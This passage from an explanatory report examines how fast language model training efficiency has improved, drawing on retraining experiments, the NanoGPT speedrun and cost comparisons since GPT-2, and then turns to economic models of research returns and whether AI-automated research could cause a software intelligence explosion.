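| Mixture-of-experts and newer components | 2.6 | 12% |
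| All changes | 3,360 | 100% |

The shares use logarithms because the gains multiply. The two changes whose benefits depend on scale account for 88% of the total.

Gundlach and colleagues calculated the 3.7 rather than measuring it in training runs. They assumed that Hoffmann and colleagues' formula for loss was correct and worked out how much compute a developer would waste by following the older rule. The two rules recommend similar model sizes for small compute budgets but very different ones for large budgets, so the calculated gain rises from about 1.0 at 10¹⁹ FLOP to 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² and 18 at 10²⁴. The calculation also assumes that developers followed the older rule, but for many of the models nobody knows whether they did.

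A 3,360-fold gain from 2012 to 2023 averages 2.1-fold a year, but it is still 6.5 times smaller than the historical figure of 22,000. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, better tokenizers, many small innovations they didn't test, or errors in their exponents could account for the rest.

### How far to trust the extrapolation

The largest LSTM had 20.5 million parameters and trained on 40 tokens per parameter, which takes about 10¹⁷ FLOP. The extrapolation extends to more than 100,000 times that compute. If a 2023 model was 3,360 times as efficient, an LSTM would have needed about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match it, and no one has trained an LSTM near that scale. Ho (2026), in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, calls the extrapolation heroic and points out that the way gains depend on scale could change at larger scales.

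Over this distance, a small error in the slope changes the total greatly. Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the LSTM and transformer exponents by 25% in each direction while keeping the curves fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOP. The total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860, which includes the historical figure. An earlier version of their paper put the total at 6,930, about twice the current one. So the experiments can't show that the historical figure is too high, and a total close to that figure wouldn't be strong evidence for it either. The conclusion that most of the gain depends on scale is more reliable, since it held in all of their variations.

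The LSTM's slope depends on how well the researchers tuned the model. They tested eight learning rates at each of 11 sizes, in short runs, and checked that one layer worked better than two, but they took most of the other settings from a 2017 study. When they removed one of these, dropout, which limits overfitting, the loss of a small LSTM fell from 6.5 to 5.9, which suggests that other inherited settings could matter too. Lourie and colleagues needed hundreds of random configurations per size to get an accurate scaling law for transformers, which researchers understand much better than LSTMs.

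If the inherited settings suit small LSTMs better than large ones, the fitted slope is too shallow and the transformer's advantage is overstated. The LSTM also learned from only 32 tokens at a time, while the transformer could use 128. On the other hand, 128 tokens is only about a paragraph, and longer texts might have favoured the transformer more because it is better at using distant words.

Other evidence supports at least the direction of the result. An earlier study of speech models also found a steeper slope for transformers. At 2017 levels of compute, Gundlach and colleagues' curves give the transformer a gain of about 77, compared with the 60 that Ho and colleagues estimated from historical models. Sanderson and colleagues estimated 20 to 50 from published translation results at around 10¹⁹ FLOP. The transformer's advantage probably grew with scale, but the figure of 352 at 2023 levels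 could easily be several times too high or too low.

### Why the rate depends on the reference model

Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the efficiency gain from the same mixture-of-experts models grows by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but does not grow when measured against ordinary, or dense, transformers. The table follows such models for three years, assuming that training compute grows by a factor of 4.1 a year, nobody invents anything new, and the gain over the LSTM starts at a factor of 1,000.

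| Year | Compute used (FLOP) | Gain over an LSTM | LSTM compute needed to match | Gain over a dense transformer | Dense transformer compute needed to match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10²² | 1,000 | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 2 | 2.0 × 10²² |
| 1 | 4.1 × 10²² | 1,630 | 6.7 × 10²⁵ | 2 | 8.2 × 10²² |
| 2 | 1.7 × 10²³ | 2,660 | 4.5 × 10²⁶ | 2 | 3.4 × 10²³ |
| 3 | 6.9 × 10²³ | 4,330 | 3.0 × 10²⁷ | 2 | 1.4 × 10²⁴ |

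Only the comparison with dense transformers tells a developer who already uses them how much the recipe has improved.

Efficiency gains that grow with scale complicate forecasts based on long historical trends. A rate measured against a 2012 recipe includes the one-time switch to transformers, whose benefit grows with training compute. If compute stopped growing, that part of the trend would stop too. Whether this would also limit automated AI research depends on how much progress comes from new ideas that work at a fixed scale.

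### Old and new data

Gundlach and colleagues trained all their models on the same corpus, so their experiments don't measure the effect of better data. Beren Millidge argues in the essay *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that data matters more than anything else in the recipe. Millidge's main example is Alibaba's Qwen3, which has almost the same architecture and training setup as Meta's much weaker Llama 2. Llama 2 learned mostly from web pages, while Qwen3 also learned from large amounts of synthetic maths, code and exam-style questions similar to the benchmarks. Spending on data also supports this argument, since Scale AI and Surge AI, which sell training data, each had revenue of around $1 billion.

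The comparison between Qwen3 and Llama 2 doesn't isolate data quality, because Qwen3's corpus was also larger and took more compute to train on. Millidge acknowledged the lack of detailed evidence and proposed training models with old and new recipes on old and new data, using the same compute, to see where the gains come from.

Patel and Han ran such an experiment in 2026. They chose a public model recipe and a public corpus to represent each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained the combinations at budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP. For each combination, they looked for the best balance between model size and amount of data, then scored the result on the OLMES benchmark set.

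| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Gain at 10¹⁹ FLOP | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Model recipe, from GPT-2 to OLMo-2 | 3.7 | 1.24 |
| Data, from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb | 12.0 | 1.51 |
| Both together | About 15 | 1.57 |

On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for about two-thirds of the sum of the two separate gains. The result supports Millidge's view, though only for filtered web text. Patel and Han didn't test synthetic or expert-written data, which Millidge considers especially important.

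The joint gain of 15 is surprisingly small, since multiplying the two separate gains would give 44. Yet Patel and Han describe data and model improvements as mostly independent, because adding a model effect to a data effect explained 88% of the variation in benchmark scores. Both findings can be true, because a benchmark point can take more compute to gain at one part of the scale than at another. The effects on scores may therefore add up even if the compute gains don't multiply. Multiplying the separate gains would greatly exaggerate the progress, as it would with Gundlach and colleagues' components.

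The choice of benchmarks also affected the results. Models trained on the Pile scored much worse than those trained on the older OpenWebText, probably because many of the Pile's sources, such as patents, code and legal opinions, do little to help a model answer multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. The 2022 model recipe, NeoX, scored worse than GPT-2 at 10¹⁹ FLOP but had a lower loss on held-out educational text. Both the models and the corpora might rank differently on a programming test.

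Tuning is another weakness. Patel and Han tuned the peak learning rate at five combinations of model size and data, then fitted a rule to set it for the rest. For OLMo-2, they used settings its makers had published for small models, which may have given the newest recipe a better-tuned start. They say the true uncertainty about the model gains is larger than their error bars show.

They also doubt that the data gains would hold at larger scales. A small model has little capacity, so poor text takes the place of something useful, but a large model may be able to learn both. Strict filtering also leaves less text. A developer training on trillions of tokens might have to repeat a filtered corpus dozens of times, which can be worse than using more text of lower average quality. The measured model gains may be too low, because much of the model work solved problems that occur in very large runs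 but not in runs of 10¹⁹ FLOP.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public competition to train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to a loss of 3.28 on a fixed web corpus, as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. Every record comes with its code, so the competition provides an unusually complete history of improvements to one small model. According to METR (2026), 36 contributors set 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026 and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes (about 86 seconds), a 31-fold speedup. In June, Yiping Wang (2026) reported an AI-assisted record of 77.34 seconds.

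The speedrun's 31-fold speedup in 22 months works out to a factor of 6.5 per year, but much of it came from catching up with existing techniques. METR sorted the records by where their ideas came from and attributed a factor of 6.7 to techniques imported from elsewhere, 3.0 to adaptations of existing work, and 1.6 to ideas invented in the speedrun, including the Muon optimizer. The inventions alone amount to a factor of about 1.3 per year.

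In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (March 2026), Gundlach spread the speedrun's progress over the seven years since GPT-2, because the speedrun started from a GPT-2-style recipe. This gives a gain in FLOP efficiency of about 1.61 times a year with data and model size held fixed. Parker Whitfill's separate analysis of the speedrun, which METR cites, found a similar rate.

Gundlach used AI tools to estimate the FLOP behind each record and concluded that software improvements that don't reduce FLOP contributed a factor of only about 1.1 to the speedup. That may be too low. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* attributes about 9 of the 28 seconds saved over those three months of 2025 to engineering, such as faster attention code. The starting code was also already well optimized. Whitfill estimated that training on fixed hardware became 707 times faster between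 2019 and 2026, including gains from lower-precision arithmetic, FlashAttention and similar changes.

Gundlach's 1.61 a year is close to the 1.58 that the team's earlier experiments implied at about 10¹⁸ FLOP, but partly by coincidence. The 1.58 covers 2012 to 2023 and includes the switch from LSTMs to transformers, which happened before the speedrun's 2019 starting point. For 2019 to 2023, which both analyses cover, the experiments imply a 2.85-fold total gain, compared with 6.77-fold at the speedrun rate. Gundlach suspects that the experiments missed some innovations and that some speedrun tricks are specific to the competition.

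The speedrun's gains seem to persist with a moderate increase in model size. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, they looked only slightly smaller. But contributors have spent two years adapting the recipe to one dataset, one target loss and one set of chips. Keller Jordan, who founded the competition, has said some of the changes probably won't scale.

Some apparent improvements are only noise. In July, METR (2026) let AI agents try to beat a record of 85.56 seconds. Two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, seemed to make progress, but when METR retested their final recipes, they were no faster than the starting one. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real but modest improvements. Human contributors told METR that a 1% improvement took roughly 16 hours of work.

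Because the corpus is fixed, Gundlach estimated the contribution of data separately. Andrej Karpathy matched the smallest GPT-2's score on HellaSwag with fewer than 10 billion tokens, compared with perhaps 100 billion in the original training, which suggests a tenfold gain. For the largest GPT-2, the gain was only three- to fourfold. Using the tenfold figure raises the estimate of total progress to about 2.2 times a year. However, OpenAI trained GPT-2 on the same text many times, while Karpathy used a much larger corpus with little repetition. Gundlach guesses that better text alone would account for a two- to fourfold gain.

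### Splitting up the fall in cost since GPT-2

Karpathy's nanochat project offers a similar comparison in dollars. Willison (2026) reports that training the largest GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and that by January 2026 Karpathy could beat its score on a set of 22 tests for about $73. The cost fell 600-fold in seven years, or by a factor of 2.5 a year, but some of that fall came from cheaper computing.

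Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, suggests this rough breakdown:

| Cause | Factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 |
| Better use of the hardware | 2.5 |
| Better data | 8 |
| Product | 600 |

Byrnes chose these factors to show that the 600-fold fall is compatible with a modest role for learning algorithms, so their product isn't independent evidence. The hardware factor is also uncertain. Gundlach compared rental prices and peak speeds and found that computing became about 11 times cheaper between 2019 and 2024 alone. Dividing 600 by 6 or 11 leaves a 100-fold or 55-fold gain from everything else, which is 1.9-fold or 1.8-fold a year.

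Byrnes claims more broadly that, apart from the transformer and Hoffmann and colleagues' correction to model size, learning algorithms have improved less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. Better data has also helped. Byrnes argues that using hardware more efficiently can't keep producing exponential gains, because utilization can't exceed 100%. Figures collected by a commenter support this. Large training runs achieved about 30% of peak speed in 2019, 46% in 2022 and 38% to 43% in 2024. Engineers mostly kept utilization from falling as clusters grew.

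This can lead to double counting. Suppose a developer buys more chips and utilization drops from 60% to 40% because the chips spend longer exchanging data. If engineers then bring it back to 60%, the developer may record a 1.5-fold efficiency gain. But an outsider who assumes a steady 60% has already counted that gain as growth in compute. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that efficiency was growing about 4-fold a year, and Byrnes suspects that this figure includes some gains of this kind.

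The same commenter objected that Byrnes's estimate relied on experiments with only a few components, while DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 use dozens of newer techniques. A member of Gundlach's team replied that their paper covers innovations only up to mid-2023. Byrnes raised the estimate from 3–5 to 10 in response to such comments, so it is better read as an informed guess than as a measurement.

Another objection concerned Gopher, DeepMind's 2021 model. It used about a tenth as much compute as two families of open models from 2023, Cerebras-GPT and Pythia, to reach the same HellaSwag scores. Byrnes favors data as the explanation, because Gopher's corpus had about 20 times as much text from books. The example shows that one developer's recipe can be ahead of public recipes released two years later, though it doesn't settle whether data or algorithms mattered more.

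### Comparing the experimental and historical rates

| Evidence | Period | Includes better data? | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, measured in tiny models | 2012–2023 | No | 1.2 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | 2012–2023 | No | 2.1 |
| Patel and Han, model recipes only | 2019–2025 | No | 1.24 |
| Patel and Han, model recipes and data | 2019–2025 | Yes | 1.57 |
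| NanoGPT speedrun, Gundlach's analysis | 2019–2026 | No | 1.6 |
| NanoGPT speedrun, with Gundlach's allowance for data | 2019–2026 | Yes | 2.2 |
| GPT-2 to nanochat, without cheaper hardware | 2019–2026 | Yes | 1.8–1.9 |

Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate from historical losses was a factor of 2.7 a year, but these experiments may conflict with it less than that figure suggests. Patel and Han's factor of 1.57 a year means that the compute needed halves every 18 months, which is within the 90% interval of 2 to 22 months in the published version of Ho and colleagues' study. The experiments also suggest that Whitfill's largest correction for selection bias goes too far, since it would reduce progress to a factor of 1.13 a year, less than even the tiny models showed.

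Scale dependence could explain most of the remaining difference. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated a 3,360-fold gain, which on a logarithmic scale is 81% of the historical 22,000-fold gain. The remaining factor of 6.5 is only about 1.2 times a year. Better data probably contributed less here than in the benchmark studies, because Ho and colleagues measured loss on fixed texts, and a training corpus lowers that loss mainly by resembling those texts.

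A reader of Byrnes's post pointed out a weakness in this explanation. Ho and colleagues' data include many transformers of different sizes and dates. If recipes had stopped improving after 2018, later models should have done no better than earlier ones with the same compute, and the fit should have shown no progress in those years. But newer models also tend to be larger, so the fit can't separate date from compute very well. It also uses the same exponents for LSTMs and transformers. Some of the transformer's growing advantage could therefore appear in the fit as steady progress.

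Switching from LSTMs can't explain the faster efficiency gains that researchers have found in benchmark scores since 2023, because the models in those studies were already transformers. Anson Ho notes that capabilities also improved over the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute. Scale dependence can't explain that, and Ho thinks better data is a more likely cause. Ho's best guess is that efficiency improves 10-fold a year, which would amount to a million-fold improvement in the roughly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Patel and Han's rate would give a 15-fold improvement over the same period.

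The following calculation uses fairly generous assumptions to see how much of the difference known causes could cover.

| Source of progress | Assumption | Factor per year | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small-scale gains from recipes and public data | Patel and Han's joint rate continues | 1.57 | 1.6 |
| Scale-dependent architecture | Developers adopt mixture-of-experts models over three years, for a gain of 7 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
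| Post-training | Reasoning models bring a tenfold gain over two years | 3.2 | 9.5 |

Tian and colleagues found the gain of 7 for a favourable design at 10²² FLOP, and Epoch AI estimated the tenfold gain for the first reasoning models. Together with the small-scale rate, these gains bring progress almost to Anson Ho's guess of 10. But they are one-off gains, so the rate would fall once every developer had adopted both changes. Some of the tenfold gain also reflects uncounted compute. If that compute accounted for a factor of two, post-training would contribute a factor of 2.2 a year instead of 3.2, and the total would be 6.7.

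The total may also be too high because gains often fail to multiply, as both sets of experiments found. It exceeds the 3.5 times a year that Whitfill and colleagues estimated from time horizons, so their estimate leaves no gap to explain. But Aaron Scher's estimates of catch-up progress, 16 to 60 times a year, are about 2 to 6 times the total. Distillation, expert-written data, training for particular benchmarks and differences between developers could all contribute to that gap. How much each contributes is unknown, because no published experiment has retrained old and new recipes with modern post-training included.

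## What economic models say about the returns to further research

Training became more efficient while developers were hiring more researchers and buying more chips every year. A forecast of what further research will achieve depends on how much of the past progress came from the added researchers and how much from the added chips. This split matters most if AI systems take over the research, because a developer could then add researchers just by running more copies of those systems.

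Economists summarise the productivity of research in one number, r, called the returns to research. When cumulative research effort doubles, efficiency rises by a factor of 2 to the power r. That factor is 1.6 if r is 0.7 and 2.8 if r is 1.5.

### Why r = 1 is the threshold

Suppose that AI can do all of a developer's research and that the number of chips is fixed. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. But the next doubling takes more work, because researchers find the easiest improvements first. It takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last one, and twice as many researchers do it, so:

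time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(1/r − 1)

With r = 0.7, each doubling takes 2.7 times as much work as the one before and 35% more time. With r = 1.5, it takes 1.6 times as much work and 21% less time. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, Forethought, 2025) illustrates such cases with a first doubling that takes a month. The table gives the length of each doubling in days.

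| Doubling | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Second | 40 | 30 | 24 |
| Third | 54 | 30 | 19 |
| Fourth | 73 | 30 | 15 |
| Fifth | 98 | 30 | 12 |
| All five (a 32-fold gain) | 296 | 150 | 100 |

Progress slows over time when r is 0.7, but it can still be fast at first. A 32-fold gain in ten months is more than developers have recently achieved from software and extra compute together. If training compute grows 5-fold a year and efficiency 3-fold, effective compute grows 15-fold a year.

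When r is 1.5, progress speeds itself up, which researchers call a software intelligence explosion. Taken literally, the formula gives infinitely many doublings within 145 days. r would have to fall as software approached its physical limits, but nobody knows how far away those are. Training new models also takes time. GPT-4.5's final run probably lasted at least 90 days, far longer than the fifth doubling in the table. Eth and Davidson reply that a developer could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten its runs. For example, a 30-fold gain could cut a run to a third of its length and still leave a tenfold gain for improving the model.

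### How researchers estimate r

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, use a standard economic model of research:

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

A is efficiency, I is current research effort and θ is a constant. β measures how quickly new improvements get harder to find, and λ measures how well research can be done in parallel. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if it is lower, they partly duplicate each other's work. The returns to research are r = λ/β. When efficiency and effort both grow at steady rates, the model reduces to a simple ratio:

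r = growth rate of A / growth rate of I

Duplicated work doesn't move the threshold, but it makes any speedup or slowdown more gradual. With λ = 0.5, each doubling would take 16% more time than the last if r were 0.7, and 11% less if r were 1.5.

The simple ratio can be badly wrong when growth isn't steady. Erdil and colleagues had unusually good data for Stockfish, an open-source chess engine whose developers test every proposed change. Its efficiency grew by 55% a year and the number of tests by 23%, so the simple ratio gives an r of 2.4. But efficiency had jumped in 2020, when the developers added a neural network. Fitting the full model to 255 measurements of progress gave an r of 0.83.

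For other kinds of software, the researchers had only one average rate of progress per field, and they measured effort by counting the people who wrote relevant papers. They started with a very wide range of possible values for r (with 90% of the probability between 0.03 and 37) and used the data to narrow it.

| Field | Measure of research effort | Central estimate of r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
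| Computer chess | Tests of proposed changes | 0.83 | 0.58–1.07 |
| Computer vision | Authors | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | Authors | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| Solvers for logical formulas | Authors | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming | Authors | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |

(The chess interval is calculated from the standard error.)

These intervals assume that the model is right and that counting authors is a fair measure of effort. Erdil and colleagues use data on the whole US economy to show how unreliable such assumptions can be. Their central estimate is about 0.25, but the data are also consistent with the measured research effort having had no effect on productivity. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a summary of the work, gives the most weight to chess, where the data are best. It also notes that the threshold of 1 applies to the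 efficiency of running AI researchers, whereas the computer vision estimate is about the efficiency of training.

Eth and Davidson give more weight to computer vision because it is the field closest to modern AI. They argue that r could be up to twice as high because post-training improvements multiply the gains from better training, and perhaps twice as high again because new software adds abilities as well as efficiency. This gives a range of about 1 to 4, which they lower to between 0.5 and 2 for a developer with a fixed stock of chips. All of these adjustments are judgements, so the final range has much weaker support than the original estimates.

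*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, estimates r for language models using two measures of research effort. Counting papers gave a central estimate of r above 1, higher than for computer vision. The second measure combined OpenAI's compute spending and staff from 2022 to 2025. In logarithms, compute spending grew by 1.3 a year and staff by 0.85. Compute made up about two-thirds of the research budget, so combined effort grew by about 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 = 1.15 a year. Efficiency grew about threefold a year, or 1.1 in logarithms, which makes r about 0.95. This may be too low, because OpenAI also benefited from academic research, where effort probably grew more slowly.

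### Faster progress and the credit due to scale

Anson Ho argues in a February 2026 essay for Epoch AI that such estimates need two corrections, one upward and one downward. The estimates for language models assume that efficiency improves about threefold a year, but Ho now thinks the rate is closer to tenfold. Ho expects this to raise r several-fold. By the simple ratio, r would roughly double, because it depends on the logarithm of the annual gain and ln 10 is 2.1 times ln 3. Even that doubling assumes that the faster rate applied throughout the period, and Ho suspects that progress may have sped up only recently.

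The other correction lowers r, because the estimates attribute all of the efficiency gain to research when some of it came from using existing recipes with more compute. In the retraining experiments, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with compute, so the gain from switching to the transformer kept growing after its invention as developers used more compute. A developer with a fixed number of chips would no longer get this part of the gain, however many AI researchers it ran.

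Nobody has measured how large that part is for current models. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) mostly argues that an explosion is likely to be possible, but it acknowledges that if progress would be half as fast without growing training compute, r would be halved, which could very plausibly prevent an explosion. The table applies both corrections to Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI.

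| Efficiency gain per year | Share credited to research | r |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | All | 0.95 |
| 3-fold | Half | 0.48 |
| 10-fold | All | 2.0 |
| 10-fold | Half | 1.0 |

If half of the gain is due to scale, the corrections almost cancel out and r ends up close to the threshold. Ho ended up considering an explosion less likely than before, partly because researchers would probably have already found large gains at fixed compute if they were easy to find. Better data might be an exception, since it may help without more compute. Ho still sees about a 15% chance of software improving by five orders of magnitude in a single year.

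### Research labour and compute for experiments

Researchers also need compute to test their ideas, and a fixed stock of chips limits how many experiments they can run. Some models leave this limit out. Tadepalli, for example, models only the question of when AI labour can replace human labour, but warns that a shortage of compute for experiments could still prevent an explosion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) includes experiments alongside four other possible bottlenecks: human labour, training compute, data and the compute used to run AI researchers.

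Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combine labour L and research compute K into a single measure of effective research effort, F:

F = [γK^s + (1 − γ)L^s]^(1/s), where s = (σ − 1)/σ

γ sets the relative importance of compute, and σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is above 1, labour and compute are substitutes, and enough extra labour can make up for any shortage of compute. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and a fixed amount of compute puts a ceiling on F. At exactly 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ), and extra labour always helps but with diminishing returns.

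This example keeps compute at 1 and gives the two inputs equal importance (γ = 0.5).

| Research labour | F if σ = 0.5 | F if σ = 1 | F if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 32 | 266 |

With σ = 0.5, a thousand times more labour only doubles the effective research effort. An explosion would then require improvements to get easier to find as software advances. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible, since even a fixed number of human researchers could then cause an explosion. If σ is above 1, the usual condition applies and r has to exceed 1. If σ equals 1, (1 − γ) × r has to exceed 1. Ho and Whitfill put γ at about two-thirds, so r would have to be above 3. All the values in the table of corrections are well below that.

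### Why Whitfill and Wu get opposite answers

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ by studying how AI companies responded as compute became cheaper relative to wages. If the relative price of compute falls by 10% and companies raise compute per employee by more than about 10%, compute and labor are substitutes. They collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering 2014 to 2024.

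The baseline model uses raw research compute and gives a σ of 2.58, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes. The alternative model uses the number of near-frontier experiments, calculated by dividing research compute by the compute of a frontier training run, and gives a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labour achieves nothing without more experiments.

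The answer reverses because the two prices moved in opposite directions relative to wages. Raw compute became cheaper, and companies bought so much more of it that its share of their spending grew, as happens when compute and labor are substitutes. Near-frontier experiments became more expensive because frontier runs grew so quickly, yet companies also spent a growing share of their money on them, which is the pattern for complements.

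Neither estimate is reliable. Outsiders don't know how much compute these companies used for research each year, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training compute, the ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. In the alternative model, this implies that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and they warn that the result could be badly wrong. The ratio may also leave out many experiments, because OpenAI's documents listed $3 billion for training compute in 2024, but Denain and Wu estimated that its final runs cost about $480 million.

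The baseline result is also fragile. Calculating compute prices differently lowers σ to 0.89, which would make labour and compute complements. Whitfill and Wu describe their robustness checks as qualitatively similar to the main results, but an estimate below 1 changes the condition for an explosion.

### How much compute past innovations needed

The original papers behind many of the 36 innovations that Barnett catalogued used very little compute. The experiments in the original transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which a single chip sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second could complete in 28 hours. A quarter of the innovations took a negligible number of operations, often because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics and didn't require training a whole model. Some of these still needed a lot of hardware. ZeRO, a method for spreading training across many chips, was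 tested on a cluster with the computing speed of about 50 H100s.

Barnett also calculated that about half of the innovations would have been possible with no more total compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2.

These figures are far below what a developer spends to adopt an innovation. They leave out failed attempts, the earlier research that each paper built on, and most of the later work to check that the method still worked at scale. They also cover only pretraining and only methods that appeared in open models. The figures show that people can often invent a useful method cheaply, but they don't include the full cost to a company of finding out which methods to use in its next model.

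For innovations that needed significant compute, the amount required has grown about 2.5-fold a year, while the compute available per dollar has grown only 1.3-fold. If the trend continues, the median requirement will reach about 10²⁴ FLOP in 2028. But the compute used in frontier training runs has grown about 5-fold a year, so the experiments in these papers have shrunk by about half each year relative to the frontier.

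### Whether ideas need testing near full scale

Eth and Davidson argue that AI researchers could make do with small experiments. Better forecasts of the kind OpenAI made for GPT-4 would let developers skip more large runs. Careful researchers could also catch bugs before a run starts, stop experiments once the answer is clear, and concentrate on methods that need little compute, such as prompting and fine-tuning. More labour might prevent the kind of waste that occurred when a bug made the SmolLM3 team restart its main run. Running more small trials would help less, because each extra trial adds less than the one before.

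They also argue that every efficiency gain reduces the compute that experiments need. If researchers can eventually train a model as good as GPT-3 on a laptop, each of them can run GPT-3-level experiments without new chips.

Whitfill and Wu give a reason to doubt that this would help. A tenfold efficiency gain improves the final run as much as it improves the experiments. If a developer still uses all its chips for the final run, an experiment with 1% of that run's compute takes as many operations as before. The dispute therefore depends on what makes an experiment informative. Efficiency gains reduce the compute needed to test an idea if the test requires a model with a certain level of ability, but not if it requires a certain fraction of the final run's compute.

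Critics of small experiments point to ideas that would have looked useless in small models. Ho's examples are reinforcement learning from human feedback and reasoning training, which would probably have been a waste of time with GPT-2 but became very important for GPT-4 and its successors. Researchers could have thought of them earlier, but they needed large models to see that they worked. In Alex Paino's experience with GPT-4.5, many changes helped small models but stopped helping in larger ones, which suggests that the opposite mistake is common too. One outside guess is that developers test a new method with at least a hundredth of the final run's compute before relying on it.

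Defenders of small experiments reply that frontier runs have grown much faster than the world's total supply of AI compute, so the world could run fewer and fewer near-frontier experiments. Yet training efficiency kept improving. If such experiments were the main bottleneck, progress should have slowed. Barnett's figures fit this reply, since the experiments behind published innovations shrank relative to the frontier.

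The counter-reply is that individual companies may have kept running just as many near-frontier experiments. A company that spends $1 million on a final run can run 500 experiments at 0.1% of that scale for another $500,000. If its final run costs $100 million, 500 experiments at 0.1% of the new scale cost $50 million, which the company can still afford if its budget has also grown a hundredfold. Defenders of small experiments suspect that final runs have taken up a growing share of company budgets, but nobody has published figures that go back far enough to check.

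Even if the counter-reply is right, it doesn't support the strictest version of the bottleneck, in which extra labour is useless without more near-frontier experiments. If that version were true and companies had run a constant number of these experiments, effective research effort would have stayed flat, and progress should have slowed as improvements became harder to find. The historical estimates show no clear slowdown. Either the extra researchers did contribute, or larger training runs produced gains that look like the results of research. The second explanation would again make r lower than it appears.

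Ho and Whitfill think experiments would now settle more questions than further modelling would. A company could randomly assign compute budgets to its researchers and measure how much each group discovers. It could also test how often improvements found in small runs survive in large ones. The most useful version of that test needs enough compute for a frontier run, which few organisations have.

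They also warn against applying the standard model to millions of AI researchers. The model sets no limit on how much research can happen in parallel, so with enough researchers it predicts unlimited progress almost at once. In practice, researchers often have to wait for one experiment to finish before designing the next.

### Whether data would run short

Better data accounts for a large part of recent efficiency gains, and much of that data came from people. Developers filter human writing, pay experts to demonstrate tasks and build training exercises out of software that people wrote. An AI system that surpassed the best human researchers would have less to learn from these sources. Forethought argues that this would slow an intelligence explosion, but that progress would still accelerate.

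Forethought considers the amount of data the least serious problem. An efficiency gain means getting the same ability from less compute or less data, and researchers can reuse the same data in many experiments. Data quality is harder to improve once models are better than any human expert, because AI then has to create better examples than any that exist. It could do so by thinking for longer about each example, or by setting difficult problems whose answers are easier to check than to find, but both methods use scarce compute.

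Today's models learned about the transformer from a huge number of human-written tutorials, discussions and programs. If an AI system invented a replacement, there would be only a few papers about it at first. Current models need far more examples than people do to learn something new, so they might be worse at research with the replacement than with the transformer. Developers would have to generate a large body of training material or find ways for models to learn from less.

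Forethought argues that progress would keep accelerating because these handicaps would be about the same at every step. If r is 1.5 and poor data makes every doubling take 50% longer, the first five doublings in the earlier table would take 45, 36, 28, 23 and 18 days, so progress would still speed up.

The conclusion depends on the handicap staying constant. If the handicap grew by 30% with each doubling, the doublings would get slightly longer instead of shorter. This could happen if better data became steadily harder to create as models improved. Forethought would be surprised if data problems made an explosion take more than twice as long, but this is a judgement.

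### Forecasts from both sides

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimate a probability of about 60% that, once AI had fully automated AI research, software improvements alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year. They put the probability of compressing more than ten years into less than one at about 20%. A year of progress here means a year at recent rates, including the effect of growing compute. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, three years of progress amount to a gain of about 3,400-fold.

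Davidson and Houlden contrast their forecast with the scepticism of Ege Erdil, who led the 2024 study of r, and Matthew Barnett (not the Barnett who catalogued innovations). In 2025, Erdil and Barnett expected software alone to produce no more than tenfold progress. At 15-fold a year, progress would reach that limit in about ten months.

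## Measurements from inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Forecasts like these depend partly on how much AI already speeds up research, and the companies doing the research hold most of the data. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic let METR examine some of its internal records, and OpenAI published several sets of its own figures.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

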